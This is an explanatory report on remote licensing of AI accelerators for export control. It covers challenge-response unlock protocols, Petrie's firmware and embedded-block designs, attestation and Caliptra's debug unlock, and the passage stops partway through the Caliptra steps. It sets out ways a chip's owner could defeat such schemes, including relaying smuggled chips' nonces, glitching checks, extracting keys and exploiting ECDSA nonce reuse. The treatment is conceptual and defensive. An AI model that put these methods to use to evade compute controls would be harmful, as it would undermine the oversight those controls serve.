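# Challenge-response protocols for remotely unlocking licence-gated AI accelerators

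## What a licence-gated accelerator is and why it must be unlocked remotely

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic used in neural networks. Data centres use thousands of them to train AI models and serve them to users. A licence-gated accelerator works only while it holds a current licence from an outside party, such as its maker or a regulator. It stops when the licence expires and resumes when it receives a new one. Mandatory licensing of this kind is still a proposal for AI chips. Researchers have argued for it since early 2024, mostly to enforce export controls after a chip has left the country, and in some versions to enforce future agreements between states about AI.

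### One chip in one data centre

Suppose a company buys an accelerator and installs it in a server. The chip comes with an allowance of 720 hours, or thirty days of continuous work, and a counter on the chip runs down as it computes. When the counter reaches zero, a gate stops the chip from computing, although the server still has power. The gate may be a circuit or firmware (the low-level software that runs on the chip itself).

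To renew the chip's licence, the chip first produces a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before. The company's server sends the number to the issuer, the party that can grant licences. The issuer checks its records to confirm that the chip still belongs to the company that bought it and that nobody has reported it stolen. If both checks pass, the issuer writes a short message that names the chip, repeats the challenge and grants another 720 hours, then signs it with a signature that nobody else can forge. The company passes the message to the chip, which checks the signature and the number, resets its counter and opens the gate. A sensible operator would renew a few days early, so that no job stops halfway.

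The chip needs no internet connection to be unlocked. Someone could copy the challenge onto a memory stick and send it from a computer elsewhere, which is why some of the literature calls the idea "offline licensing".

Licence-gated accelerators must be unlocked remotely because there are too many for an inspector to visit each one with a key, although an inspector might be easier to trust. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the largest data centres then under construction would house hundreds of thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI accelerator). If a site has 100,000 chips on thirty-day licences, the issuer has to answer about 3,300 challenges a day, or more than two a minute. Many of the chips that worry export-control officials are also in countries that may not welcome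 American inspectors.

### Why silence has to mean "off"

Sending an "off" command to a running chip when something goes wrong would be simpler than licensing it, but the command would fail in the very cases it is meant for, because it has to travel over a network that the chip's owner controls. An owner who has smuggled the chip can filter the message at a firewall or unplug the cable. A radio receiver on the chip would not help much, since a metal-lined room blocks radio. The issuer would hear nothing back and could not tell whether the owner had blocked the command or the connection had failed.

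A licence-gated chip stops by default unless the issuer keeps authorising it, so an owner gains nothing by blocking the issuer's messages. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a dedicated security module on the chip that makes its operation depend on a licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. The report compares this to the product licences that unlock proprietary software.

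Under this scheme, an issuer can stop a chip only by declining to renew its allowance, so a missing chip keeps working until the allowance runs out. With a 30-day allowance, a chip that disappears the day after renewal can work for another 29 days, and the average is 15 days if disappearances fall at random within the cycle. A one-day allowance cuts the average to half a day, but the issuer then has to answer thirty times as many challenges, and an outage of about a day on its end would halt chips in honest data centres as well as smuggled ones. The allowance could also count operations rather than hours. An idle chip would then keep its allowance indefinitely, which is fairer to an owner with little work, but the issuer would not know by what date a missing chip will stop working.

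### The owner as adversary

The owner of a licence-gated accelerator holds the device that does the checking, carries every message to and from it, and may be the party the scheme exists to stop. Most security engineering assumes instead that the person who holds a device wants its checks to succeed, as a bank customer wants a card to keep thieves out. The closest parallels are pay-television cards and games consoles, whose makers also had to defend a product against some of the people who bought it.

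CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get round the mechanism, including a company that merely wants to evade a regulation, so an adversarial owner need not be a hostile government. Such an owner can read every challenge and licence, and can alter a licence or hold it back for a month. It can present an old, genuine licence again (a replay), or obtain a licence for one chip by passing that chip's challenge off as another's (a relay). It can also disturb the power supply, heat the chip or grind open the package, and an owner with a thousand chips can sacrifice twenty while learning how. The usual assumption is that the owner cannot forge the issuer's signature without the issuer's key.

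Researchers disagree about how much physical attack the chip must withstand. CNAS concedes that commercial security features do not generally aim to stop a well-resourced attacker who has physical access to the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues want protection against attackers potentially as capable as states. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, argues for a lower standard, under which the hardware should show evidence of tampering, as seals do in International Atomic Energy Agency nuclear inspections, but need not resist every attack.

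That seems right for a treaty partner who has agreed to inspections, but it does little about a smuggled chip, which no inspector will see. CNAS makes roughly this distinction, saying that evidence of tampering could suffice where occasional physical inspections are possible, and that full tamper-proofing matters more as inspections become rarer. In every case the protocol is only part of the defence, because it protects nothing if the owner can cut the connection between the circuit that checks licences and the gate it controls.

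### The cryptographic parts

The issuer has to mark its messages in a way that the chip can recognise but the owner cannot forge. It usually does this with a pair of keys, which are two large numbers that a computer generates together. The issuer keeps the private key secret but can publish the public key, even in the chip's data sheet, because no known computer can work out the private key from the public one.

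With the private key the issuer computes a digital signature, a short string that depends on the key and on the exact wording of the message m:

s = Sign(private key, m)

The chip then computes Verify(public key, m, s), which returns yes or no. If the owner changes "720 hours" to "7,200 hours", the result is no. A phone uses the same check to refuse a software update that the manufacturer has not signed.

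A message authentication code (MAC) does a similar job to a signature, but with one secret key, K, that both sides hold. The sender attaches a tag t = MAC(K, m) to the message m, and the receiver recomputes the tag and compares the two. A car and its key fob can recognise each other this way. MACs take less computation than signatures, but any device that can check a tag can also make one. This is a serious drawback when the chip's owner may be an adversary, because an owner who extracts K can forge licences. Signatures avoid this risk because the chip checks them with a public key, which need not be secret and cannot be used to sign licences.

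Neither tool shows by itself that a message is new, so the challenge also contains a nonce, a value that the chip uses only once. The login code that a bank texts to a customer is a familiar example. Yesterday's code no longer works, even though it came from the bank.

The chip also needs to store data that its owner must not be able to change. One-time-programmable fuses are tiny links on the silicon that a pulse of current permanently alters, or "blows". A maker can use them at the factory to write the issuer's public key into the chip, and nobody can later restore a blown fuse to swap in a different key.

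If the gate is implemented in firmware, an owner might try to replace the firmware with a version that never locks the accelerator. Secure boot defends against this by having a small program, which the maker has fixed in the silicon, check the firmware's signature before running it each time the chip powers up. Games consoles that refuse to start a modified operating system work the same way.

Attestation lets a distant party learn what a chip is and what it is running. The chip measures its own firmware and signs the result with a device key, a secret unique to that chip. NVIDIA already offers this on its recent AI accelerators. According to NVIDIA, software on the server collects the signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to an NVIDIA service, which compares them with the values that genuine firmware should produce and returns a pass or a fail. Attestation therefore runs in the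 opposite direction to licensing, because the chip sends out evidence about itself and receives no permission in return.

The issuer's private key must also be stored securely. The issuer could keep it in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant machine that uses a private key without ever releasing it. The authorities that vouch for the identity of websites keep their signing keys in HSMs. A clerk at the issuer could then get a licence signed without being able to copy the key, though the clerk could still submit the wrong licence for signing.

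### How the proposal developed

Two reports brought the idea into the policy debate in January 2024. The CNAS report, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, called it an "operating license" and proposed it primarily as a remedy for chip smuggling. It argued more broadly that a government able to control individual chips after sale could use narrower export controls, which would hurt American chip firms less. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described a very similar idea, which they called offline licensing. According to Ansari, they pointed out that NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. A maker could add logic that caps those counts at a maximum set by a licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest route and the weakest against a determined owner, because engineers designed the counters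 for debugging, and firmware can access them.

James Petrie, a researcher now at the Future of Life Institute, turned the idea into detailed designs in 2024 and 2025. The later design spreads thousands of small licence-checking circuits across the chip. O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on an August 2024 workshop, then grouped offline licensing with other hardware mechanisms, such as location checks and verifiable reports of how much computing a training run used. Their case is more conditional than the CNAS one, because they present licensing as an option that governments and developers may choose later, if the risks warrant it or when they deal with less trusted actors. They hope that the power to enforce rules would give rival countries some confidence that the other side is following them.

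Estimates of how long this would take now look somewhat optimistic. CNAS thought that leading firms could close the remaining hardware gaps in as little as eighteen months, and at most four years. On the shortest estimate, work begun in January 2024 would have produced a hardened chip by mid-2025. Yet in April 2026 Ansari still listed hardware-embedded enforcement among the least mature mechanisms, and cited an assessment by Barnett and colleagues that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. Once developed, the feature would take perhaps another four years to reach enough of the world's chips.

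CNAS was probably right that many of the required technologies are common. Signatures, secure boot and attestation are widely deployed, and according to the CNAS report, some commercial hardware already uses operating licences. It is harder to make these technologies work against an owner who wants to defeat them. CNAS proposed doing this in stages, starting with a firmware version for exports to places where diversion is likely, followed by tamper-evident chips and then tamper-resistant ones.

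### Where things stand in December 2026

Published evidence suggests that no AI accelerator needs a renewable licence to run, though it does not rule one out for every maker and country. In remarks that Wccftech quotes from Reuters, NVIDIA said "There is no kill switch" and that neither it nor any remote actor can disable its GPUs.

NVIDIA does have a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025. The customer installs a small program on its servers that streams readings on temperature, power, errors and configuration to a cloud service run by NVIDIA. NVIDIA initially described the software as "opt-in" and stressed that it only reads data and cannot change how a GPU operates. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it will require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI accelerators) outside the United States, so that they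 can verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. The service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

The location check uses server readings and communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Because no signal can travel faster than light, a reply that returns within a millisecond cannot have come from more than about 150 kilometres away. The identity check does not cover all three GPU generations that Fleet Intelligence supports. NVIDIA offers attestation only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

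Much about the requirement is still vague. *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) noted that NVIDIA had given no start date and no exact method for checking location during an audit, and TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* found no disclosed penalty for customers who fail to comply. Customers may still have their own reason to adopt the tool. An executive at a reseller with a hub in Malaysia told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his firm would gladly adopt it if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

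Fleet Intelligence gives less control over GPUs than a licence would. Going by NVIDIA's description, an operator could uninstall the program and keep every GPU running. The operator would disappear from the dashboard, which would raise suspicion, but the remedy would then be a visit or a refusal to sell more chips.

American legislation points the same way. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced on 15 May 2025 with seven colleagues from both parties, would have the Commerce Department set standards for "chip security mechanisms". A House committee approved a revised text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's central clauses, which would require exported chips to carry, within a year of enactment,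 a mechanism for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them, as far as is practicable with techniques feasible at the time. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and periodic on-site audits count, so Commerce could meet the requirement without altering any chips. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that periodic audits give a smuggler time to move the evidence. That is a fair objection, and it is one reason some people want a chip that stops working by itself.

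It is unclear whether the industry considers chip tracking feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical discussions, but never in writing, that of course they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation. The dispute is about locating chips, so it provides little evidence on whether anyone could build a licence gate that can't be bypassed.

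The Act is not yet law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, citing unnamed sources, reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bill needed to join the annual defence package on Thursday 3 December 2026. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century, but it had not yet published or voted on the final text. Eastland describes the bill's requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring. Licensing could still return, because the House committee's version also told Commerce to study further safeguards against misuse and theft, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, but an order to study safeguards does not require anyone to build a licence gate.

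No licensed AI chip is available to take apart, so any judgement of the idea has to rest on published designs and on the record of chips that use similar exchanges for other purposes. One question is whether an owner who sees every challenge and licence can work out the secret needed to write its own licences. Another is what that owner, or an eavesdropper, could do with recordings of old exchanges. If the cryptography withstands both attacks, the remaining question is whether the scheme then depends entirely on the issuer, which might lose its key, have it stolen or decline to use it.

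## The unlock exchange with a public-key signature

The thirty-day renewal in the earlier example follows a short protocol that must work even if the owner reads, copies and alters every message.

### The exchange step by step

Let ID be the chip's device identity, a number that the maker assigns at the factory, and let A be the allowance that the chip has left. The issuer's private and public keys are sk and pk, and v is their version number, in case the issuer ever replaces them. One unlock exchange then runs as follows:

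1. The chip draws a random nonce N, stores it and outputs (ID, N).
2. The owner forwards (ID, N) to the issuer.
3. The issuer looks up ID in its records. If the chip qualifies for a licence, the issuer chooses an allowance a, writes the message m = (ID, N, a, v), computes s = Sign(sk, m) and sends back (m, s).
4. The owner passes (m, s) to the chip.
5. The chip checks that Verify(pk, m, s) returns yes, that the ID in m is its own, and that the N in m is the one it stored. If all three checks pass, it sets A to A + a and erases N.

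The chip has to erase N as soon as it adds the allowance. Otherwise the owner could present the same licence repeatedly and collect another 720 hours each time. The chip also has to remember N while the request is in transit, which might take a day if someone carries it out of an isolated data centre by hand. If the chip keeps N in ordinary memory and the server loses power before the licence arrives, the licence will be useless and the owner will have to start again.

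Each field in the signed message blocks a particular trick, though some matter more than others. Without the nonce, the chip could not distinguish this month's licence from last month's, and the owner could reuse one genuine licence for ever. Without the allowance, the chip would have to add a fixed amount set by the maker at the factory. That would work, but the issuer could not give a shorter licence to a customer it had doubts about, or shorten everyone's in an emergency. Sending the allowance alongside the licence but outside the signature would be much worse, because the owner could then change it.

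The key version is the least necessary field. A chip with one public key does not need it, and a chip with several could try each key in turn.

A nonce alone stops an owner from loading one licence into thousands of chips, since no other chip will have drawn the same number. But if the licence doesn't also contain a device ID, the owner can mislead the issuer about which chip the licence unlocks. One of the two main published designs has this weakness.

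Finally, the chip has to protect pk from alteration, because an owner who could replace it with their own public key could sign licences that the chip would accept.

### Why old licences do not help the owner forge a new one

The private key never leaves the issuer, but the issuer uses it to compute every licence. An owner who collects enough licences might therefore try to recover the key, or to forge a valid licence without it. *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) gave the definition that cryptographers still use for what a signature scheme should prevent.

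In an adaptive chosen-message attack, the attacker knows the public key and can ask the signer to sign any messages it likes, choosing each one after seeing the previous signatures. The attacker succeeds if it then produces a valid signature on any message the signer never signed, even a meaningless one. This is called an existential forgery. A signature scheme is unforgeable if no attacker can produce such a forgery in a feasible amount of time, except with negligible probability.

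More formally, the attacker receives signatures s₁, …, s_q on messages m₁, …, m_q of its choice, and wins if it outputs a pair (m*, s*) such that Verify(pk, m*, s*) = yes and m* is not among m₁, …, m_q. "Feasible" means that the attacker's running time is bounded by some polynomial in the security parameter k, which sets the key length. "Negligible" means that, for every positive polynomial p, the chance of winning is below 1/p(k) once k is large enough.

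The owner of a licence-gated chip is much like the imaginary attacker. The nonce is supposed to come from the chip, but the issuer sees only a number sent by the owner's server. The owner could send any number, and could choose each new one after examining the previous licence.

An older scheme by Michael Rabin shows the danger of that freedom. The signer publishes n, the product of two secret prime numbers, and signs a message by finding its square root modulo n (working with remainders after division by n). Rabin showed that forging signatures is as hard as factoring n, provided that the attacker can't choose what the signer signs. If the attacker can choose, they pick a random x and ask for a signature on x². The signer doesn't know which root the attacker started from, so about half the time it returns a root y that is neither x nor −x. The greatest common divisor of x + y and n is then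 one of the secret primes, which gives the attacker the private key. If an issuer signed bare nonces in this way, a dishonest owner could expect to be able to forge any unlock signature after about two requests.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their scheme resists such attacks as long as factoring large numbers is hard. The designs for AI chips mostly use a different scheme, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), because its keys are short and its circuits small. ECDSA relies on arithmetic on the points of a curve, where multiplying a point by a number is easy but undoing the multiplication is thought to be infeasible. The private key sk is a large number, and the public key is the point sk × P, where P is a fixed public point.

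To sign a message m, the issuer picks a fresh secret number k (unrelated to the security parameter above), derives a number r from the point k × P, and computes

s = k⁻¹ (H(m) + r · sk)

where H(m) is a hash, a short fingerprint of the message. The signature is the pair (r, s). The owner knows r, s and H(m), which leaves one equation with two unknowns, k and sk. A second licence supplies another equation but also another unknown, because the issuer picks a new k each time. A thousand licences therefore leave the owner with a thousand equations and a thousand and one unknowns.

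That argument explains why simple algebra fails, but other attacks might still work. ECDSA needs the curve problem to be hard, but nobody has shown that this is enough without further assumptions, so confidence in it also comes from more than twenty years of heavy use. The issuer also needs good random numbers. If the issuer's machine ever uses the same k for two different licences, the owner has two equations in two unknowns and can solve them for sk. A large enough quantum computer could also calculate sk from the public key, which would be a problem for a chip whose checking circuit cannot change after manufacture.

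The definition is somewhat stricter than licensing needs. A forged licence for a random nonce is useless unless some chip happens to draw that nonce. An owner needs a licence for the particular challenge its chip has issued, and Goldwasser and colleagues call forging one selective forgery, which they rank as harder. An issuer with a sound signature scheme and a well-protected key can therefore let owners see every licence it has ever issued.

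### Petrie's firmware design

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version that Petrie thought existing chips could run, which has no challenge. The issuer, in his case a regulator, signs a small file containing a device ID, a licence ID and a number of clock cycles. His example grants 10¹⁵ cycles, a little under six days of work on a chip that runs at two billion cycles a second. He chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they track running time closely, which makes them easy to write rules about.

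When the chip starts up, or when its allowance runs out, the firmware looks for a stored licence that it has not used. It verifies the signature, then checks that the device ID matches the chip's and that the licence ID is higher than any it has accepted. It then records the new licence ID and starts counting down. If it finds no suitable licence, it reports an error and blocks computation.

The rising licence ID replaces the nonce. Because the licence does not depend on a number from the chip, the regulator can write several in advance, and the owner of an isolated data centre only has to send a list of device IDs, by email if necessary. But the chip must record used licences in memory that the owner cannot roll back, and Petrie was unsure how much suitable memory the H100 has to spare. For chips without it, he suggests that the chip send a random request when it starts up and wait for a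 signed reply, which is essentially the exchange described above.

Updating the firmware on chips already sold would be much faster than designing new ones. Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version and about a year to deployment, though he acknowledged that details of the chips' architecture were not public. He inferred from NVIDIA's product brief that the H100 already had the most important protections, including secure boot and a mechanism that stops owners from reinstalling old firmware. The second protection is essential because owners could otherwise return to an earlier version, which carries a genuine NVIDIA signature but contains no licence check.

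The regulator's public key is stored in the firmware, and the maker's signature on the firmware keeps the owner from changing it. The scheme's security therefore depends on two private keys. Someone could use the regulator's key to issue licences, or the maker's key to sign firmware that doesn't require one. Petrie also mentions that a dishonest employee at the maker could add a back door to firmware that the company then signs as usual.

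The design's main weakness is to physical attack. All the checks run in one place, so disturbing that place at the right moment may be enough to defeat them. Petrie accepts this, but argues that such attacks may take expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, likewise concede that secure boot does not fully withstand physical attack. They also suggest that an issuer could withhold renewal of a firmware licence until auditors receive evidence that the chip's recent work complied with agreed rules.

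### Thousands of gates instead of one

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, tries to remove the single point of attack by copying the whole mechanism thousands of times across one chip. Each copy, which he calls a security block, has its own random number generator, signature checker and allowance counter, and controls a small but essential operation on the chip. His simplest example is a switch that sends packets of data left or right depending on the first bit of their address.

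Each block runs its own exchange. It generates a 128-bit nonce and accepts only a licence issued for that nonce. Another circuit on the chip collects the nonce and passes it out through the owner. The block's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, rises by a set amount with each valid licence, and falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops working. The maker builds the issuer's public key into the circuit itself. Petrie prefers this to writing the key into fuses afterwards because it leaves less room for accidental or deliberate misconfiguration.

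Repeating the check in many separate circuit blocks is meant to reverse a common security problem, in which the defender has to stop every attack but the attacker needs only one to succeed. An attacker might use a voltage dip or a laser pulse to make a block skip its check, but such glitches are unreliable, and the attacker would need thousands of them to work on separate blocks. Even if an attacker could disable any one block 99 times out of 100 without damaging the chip, the chance of disabling 1,000 blocks in a row would be only about 1 in 23,000.

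Rewiring the blocks one at a time would be slow as well. The usual tool is a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits microscopic wiring. According to Petrie, the common gallium type is too coarse for the smallest features on current AI chips. He would also put each block's security transistors right next to the ones that do its normal work, so that a slip of the beam ruins the chip. He is considering opponents such as a secret project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Such a project could probably afford to unlock a few chips by hand, but would gain little from it.

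The 1-in-23,000 figure assumes that the blocks fail independently, but some would not. If the blocks are identical, an error in their common design would open all of them at once, as would a mathematical break of ECDSA. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip, some using quantum-resistant signatures and others using a secret that the chip shares with the issuer. Because blocks may also share a power supply or reset line, he suggests randomising when each one performs its check, so that one well-timed disturbance does not affect them all.

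It is also unclear how many blocks an attacker would have to defeat. Petrie says every block in one place and the majority in another. The number depends on where the blocks sit. Makers routinely sell chips with a few faulty cores switched off, so if each block controlled only its own core, an attacker who defeated half the blocks might have an accelerator with half its cores working. Blocks on the shared paths between cores would be harder to work around, and Petrie calls for an audit of the chip's layout to confirm that several blocks control every path.

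The design would require the issuer to sign far more often. In a footnote about nonce collisions, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the number he uses for his area estimate, the issuer would need to produce ten times as many. He estimates that a chip must send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which is enough for some 600 blocks, but 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes. A large computing service could manage these quantities, but a large site with one gate per chip and thirty-day licences would generate only about two challenges a minute. An issuer could perhaps sign a single summary of all the nonces from one chip, though each block would then need extra circuitry to confirm that the summary covers its own nonce.

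### How much of the chip the blocks would take up

Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100. The signature checker dominates, at about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

The gate count seems too low. It comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011), which describes a tiny processor of 8,958 gate equivalents, a unit of circuit area based on one simple gate. That processor multiplies points on a curve, which is the hardest part of checking an ECDSA signature, but a complete checker must also hash the message and do some further arithmetic. A companion paper, *Exploring the Design Space of Prime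 Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011), presents complete checkers that need 15,747 gate equivalents for one type of curve and 16,618 for another. At those sizes, 10,000 blocks would take about 0.8% of the H100's transistors.

The curves in both papers are also rather small by current standards. An attacker could break the 9,000-gate processor's 163-bit curve in roughly 2⁸¹ steps, and the complete checkers' curves, at about 192 bits, in roughly 2⁹⁶. The minimum under American standards is now 2¹¹². If a designer moved to 256-bit numbers and only the checker's working memory grew in proportion, the total would be a little under 0.9% of the chip's transistors. The share of the chip's area could be larger still, because Petrie counts transistors, and much of an AI chip consists of memory cells that pack more tightly than logic.

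None of this undermines his conclusion that the blocks would be small. Speed should not be a problem either. Wenger and Hutter's checkers need between 0.9 and 1.4 million clock cycles per signature, which is about a millisecond at 1 GHz, and each block would check a signature only once or twice a day.

Laying out the blocks may be harder than finding enough chip area for them. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of extra circuits could complicate the physical layout, and that a flawed block could stop an honest owner's work. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's lifetime, a chip with 10,000 of them would have about a 1% chance of losing at least one. Petrie reports no manufactured chip and no simulation of a complete one, so the claims about resistance to lasers and ion beams remain untested on silicon.

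Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, even with a maker's full cooperation. It would then take more time for older chips to fall out of use.

### Submitting a smuggled chip's challenge

In the embedded design, a licence is issued in response to a nonce and doesn't identify the chip that generated it. Suppose a company in Texas has 1,000 approved accelerators and a partner abroad has 50 smuggled ones. The partner emails the smuggled chips' nonces to the company, which submits them as though they came from its own servers. The issuer sees random numbers from an approved customer and signs them. The company emails the licences back, and the smuggled chips accept them because each licence is genuine and matches the chip's nonce.

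This is a relay, and better signatures would not stop it. Goldwasser and colleagues say that obtaining a real signature from the signer does not count as forgery, just as it isn't forgery to pass around a document that somebody really signed. The signature scheme worked as intended, since only the issuer signed anything, but the issuer was wrong about what it was signing.

Limiting the number of licences each customer can receive would be of limited help. Every block starts at zero when the chip powers on, so honest owners need fresh licences after each restart, and the issuer cannot treat an extra request as proof of fraud. If a licence lasts a day and the issuer allows two per chip per day, a company that never restarts its chips has enough spare licences to run as many smuggled chips as it legitimately owns. Petrie treats how the issuer decides whom to authorise as outside the scope of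 his paper, so he may have expected the issuer to identify chips by some other means.

The simplest remedy is to put the device ID in the signed licence and have the chip compare it with its own, as in step 5 above. The company can still submit a smuggled chip's nonce under the ID of an approved chip, but the licence will contain the approved chip's ID, so the smuggled chip will reject it. This comparison involves no secret. Petrie's firmware design already does this, and requires only that the ID be unique to the chip and very hard to change.

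That is harder with thousands of blocks. Anything built into the circuit pattern is the same on every chip made from it, so an individual ID needs fuses or something similar. Each block must either store the ID itself, which makes the block larger, or read it from a store shared by all the blocks. An attacker who controlled the wires from a shared store could tell every block on a smuggled chip that it belonged to an approved one, so the scheme would again have a single weak point.

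One of Petrie's variants happens to avoid this. He suggests that some blocks could build their nonces from a permanent block ID and a counter, to guard against faulty random number generators. The issuer could then look up the block ID inside the nonce and refuse to sign for a chip it had not approved.

### Attestation brings back a secret

Attestation can also stop a relay, by showing which chip the challenge came from. Along with its nonce, the chip sends a signature made with its device key dk:

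t = Sign(dk, (ID, N, f))

where f is the firmware measurement. The maker has kept a record of the matching public key, or has issued a certificate for it. The issuer checks t before it consults its records, and signs a licence only if the chip that produced N is one it has approved. A smuggled chip can sign only as itself. The issuer also learns whether the chip is running firmware with a known flaw, which a bare ID would not reveal. Petrie's firmware paper would use attestation for this, and for showing that an owner has used its earlier licences instead of hoarding them.

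Much of the machinery for this exchange already exists in NVIDIA's GPUs. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) pieced together how attestation works on the H100 from patents, presentations and their own experiments. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into fuses on the chip during manufacture. According to the patents, only one small security processor on the chip can read this key, but according to a presentation, a different processor produces the attestation report. The report covers the chip's identity, firmware and security settings, and the chip signs it with another key, derived from identities built into the silicon. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the same procedure for a single GPU from the newer Blackwell generation.

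An issuer could not reuse these reports as they are, however. A user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, outlines the usual procedure. The party that wants the evidence generates a nonce, which shows that the report is recent, and asks the chip for a signed report that includes it. The company in Texas could therefore give an approved chip a nonce from one of the smuggled chips. It would receive a genuine report that ties the smuggled chip's nonce to the approved chip's identity, which is what it needs to deceive the issuer. To prevent this, the device key has to sign licence challenges in a separate format, and only challenges that its own chip generated.

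In the embedded design, the signature t would have to cover thousands of nonces, so a central processor would collect them and sign the list. Petrie treats everything outside the blocks as untrusted, which is reasonable when the collecting circuit only carries messages. With attestation, the issuer would rely on that processor to include only nonces from its own chip. An attacker who took over the processor could resume relaying nonces from other chips, even though the thousands of gates were intact.

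The device key also weakens one of the best arguments for public-key licensing. Petrie points out that a chip which stores only a public key has no secret for an attacker to extract. This remains true of the circuit that checks licences, but a chip that attests has to hold a private key, and its owner may have years to try to extract it. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's threat model excludes advanced physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the connections inside, as highly impractical. That may be fair for the intended use, which is to protect a cloud customer's data from whoever runs the servers, but it may not be fair for a smuggler with a laboratory and a few spare chips.

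An owner who extracted a device key would still gain much less than one who extracted a key for writing licences. The device key only signs requests, so the owner would have to keep asking the issuer for licences in the name of one approved chip. If the issuer limits what each chip may receive, a stolen key supports roughly one smuggled chip, or perhaps two if the issuer is generous about restarts, and the owner would have to extract another key for every further chip or two. The issuer could also stop answering requests signed with a key it believed was stolen.

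Attestation and the ID check work better together than either does alone. If the licence contains the approved chip's ID and the smuggled chip checks it against its own, stealing the approved chip's device key is not enough to unlock the smuggled chip. The attacker would also have to change the smuggled chip's ID. An issuer could avoid device keys by relying on the ID check alone, but it would then have no trustworthy information about the chip's firmware.

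Relying on attestation may also involve another party. Intel runs a service that verifies servers, and when a customer asks it to include an NVIDIA GPU, it forwards the evidence to NVIDIA's verification service. Intel warns that if NVIDIA's service is down, the customer gets an error instead of confirmation. A regulator that built its licensing on the same arrangement could not unlock chips during an NVIDIA outage. The regulator might avoid this by checking signatures itself, since NVIDIA publishes the device certificates through a public web service.

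Even perfect attestation does not show where a chip is. If an approved customer ships one of its own accelerators to a forbidden country but still lists it in its inventory, the chip will produce genuine challenges under its own ID, sign them with its own key and receive valid licences. Petrie's firmware paper recognises that smuggled chips could keep working through false applications, and relies on surprise inspections to find missing chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has begun to promise similar checks of customers' sites after delivery, to confirm that the chips are still where they should be.

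## Unlock protocols in chips on sale, and how their checks have failed

Chip makers already use exchanges much like the one in Petrie's designs, mostly to control who can debug a chip. A debugging port lets an engineer pause a processor, read its memory and change what it runs. Makers lock the port before selling a chip because a thief could use it too, but they need a way to unlock it when a customer returns a faulty unit.

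### Caliptra's debug unlock

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust, the part of a chip that starts first and checks the firmware that loads after it. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched it in 2022 for data-centre chips, and any chipmaker may use it. CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, maintains the design, and its *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) describes each field of the debug exchange.

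An engineer first sets a pin on the chip to signal an intention to debug it. The hardware then erases its secrets, including the one behind the chip's identity keys, before it opens any debugging port. After that:

1. The engineer's computer sends an eight-byte request that names an access level from 1 to 8.
2. The chip replies with its device identifier and a random nonce.
3. Whoever holds the private keys for that level signs the challenge with two different algorithms, and the computer sends the chip a token containing both signatures and the matching public keys.
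4. The chip hashes the public keys and compares the result with the hash that its maker stored in fuses for that level.
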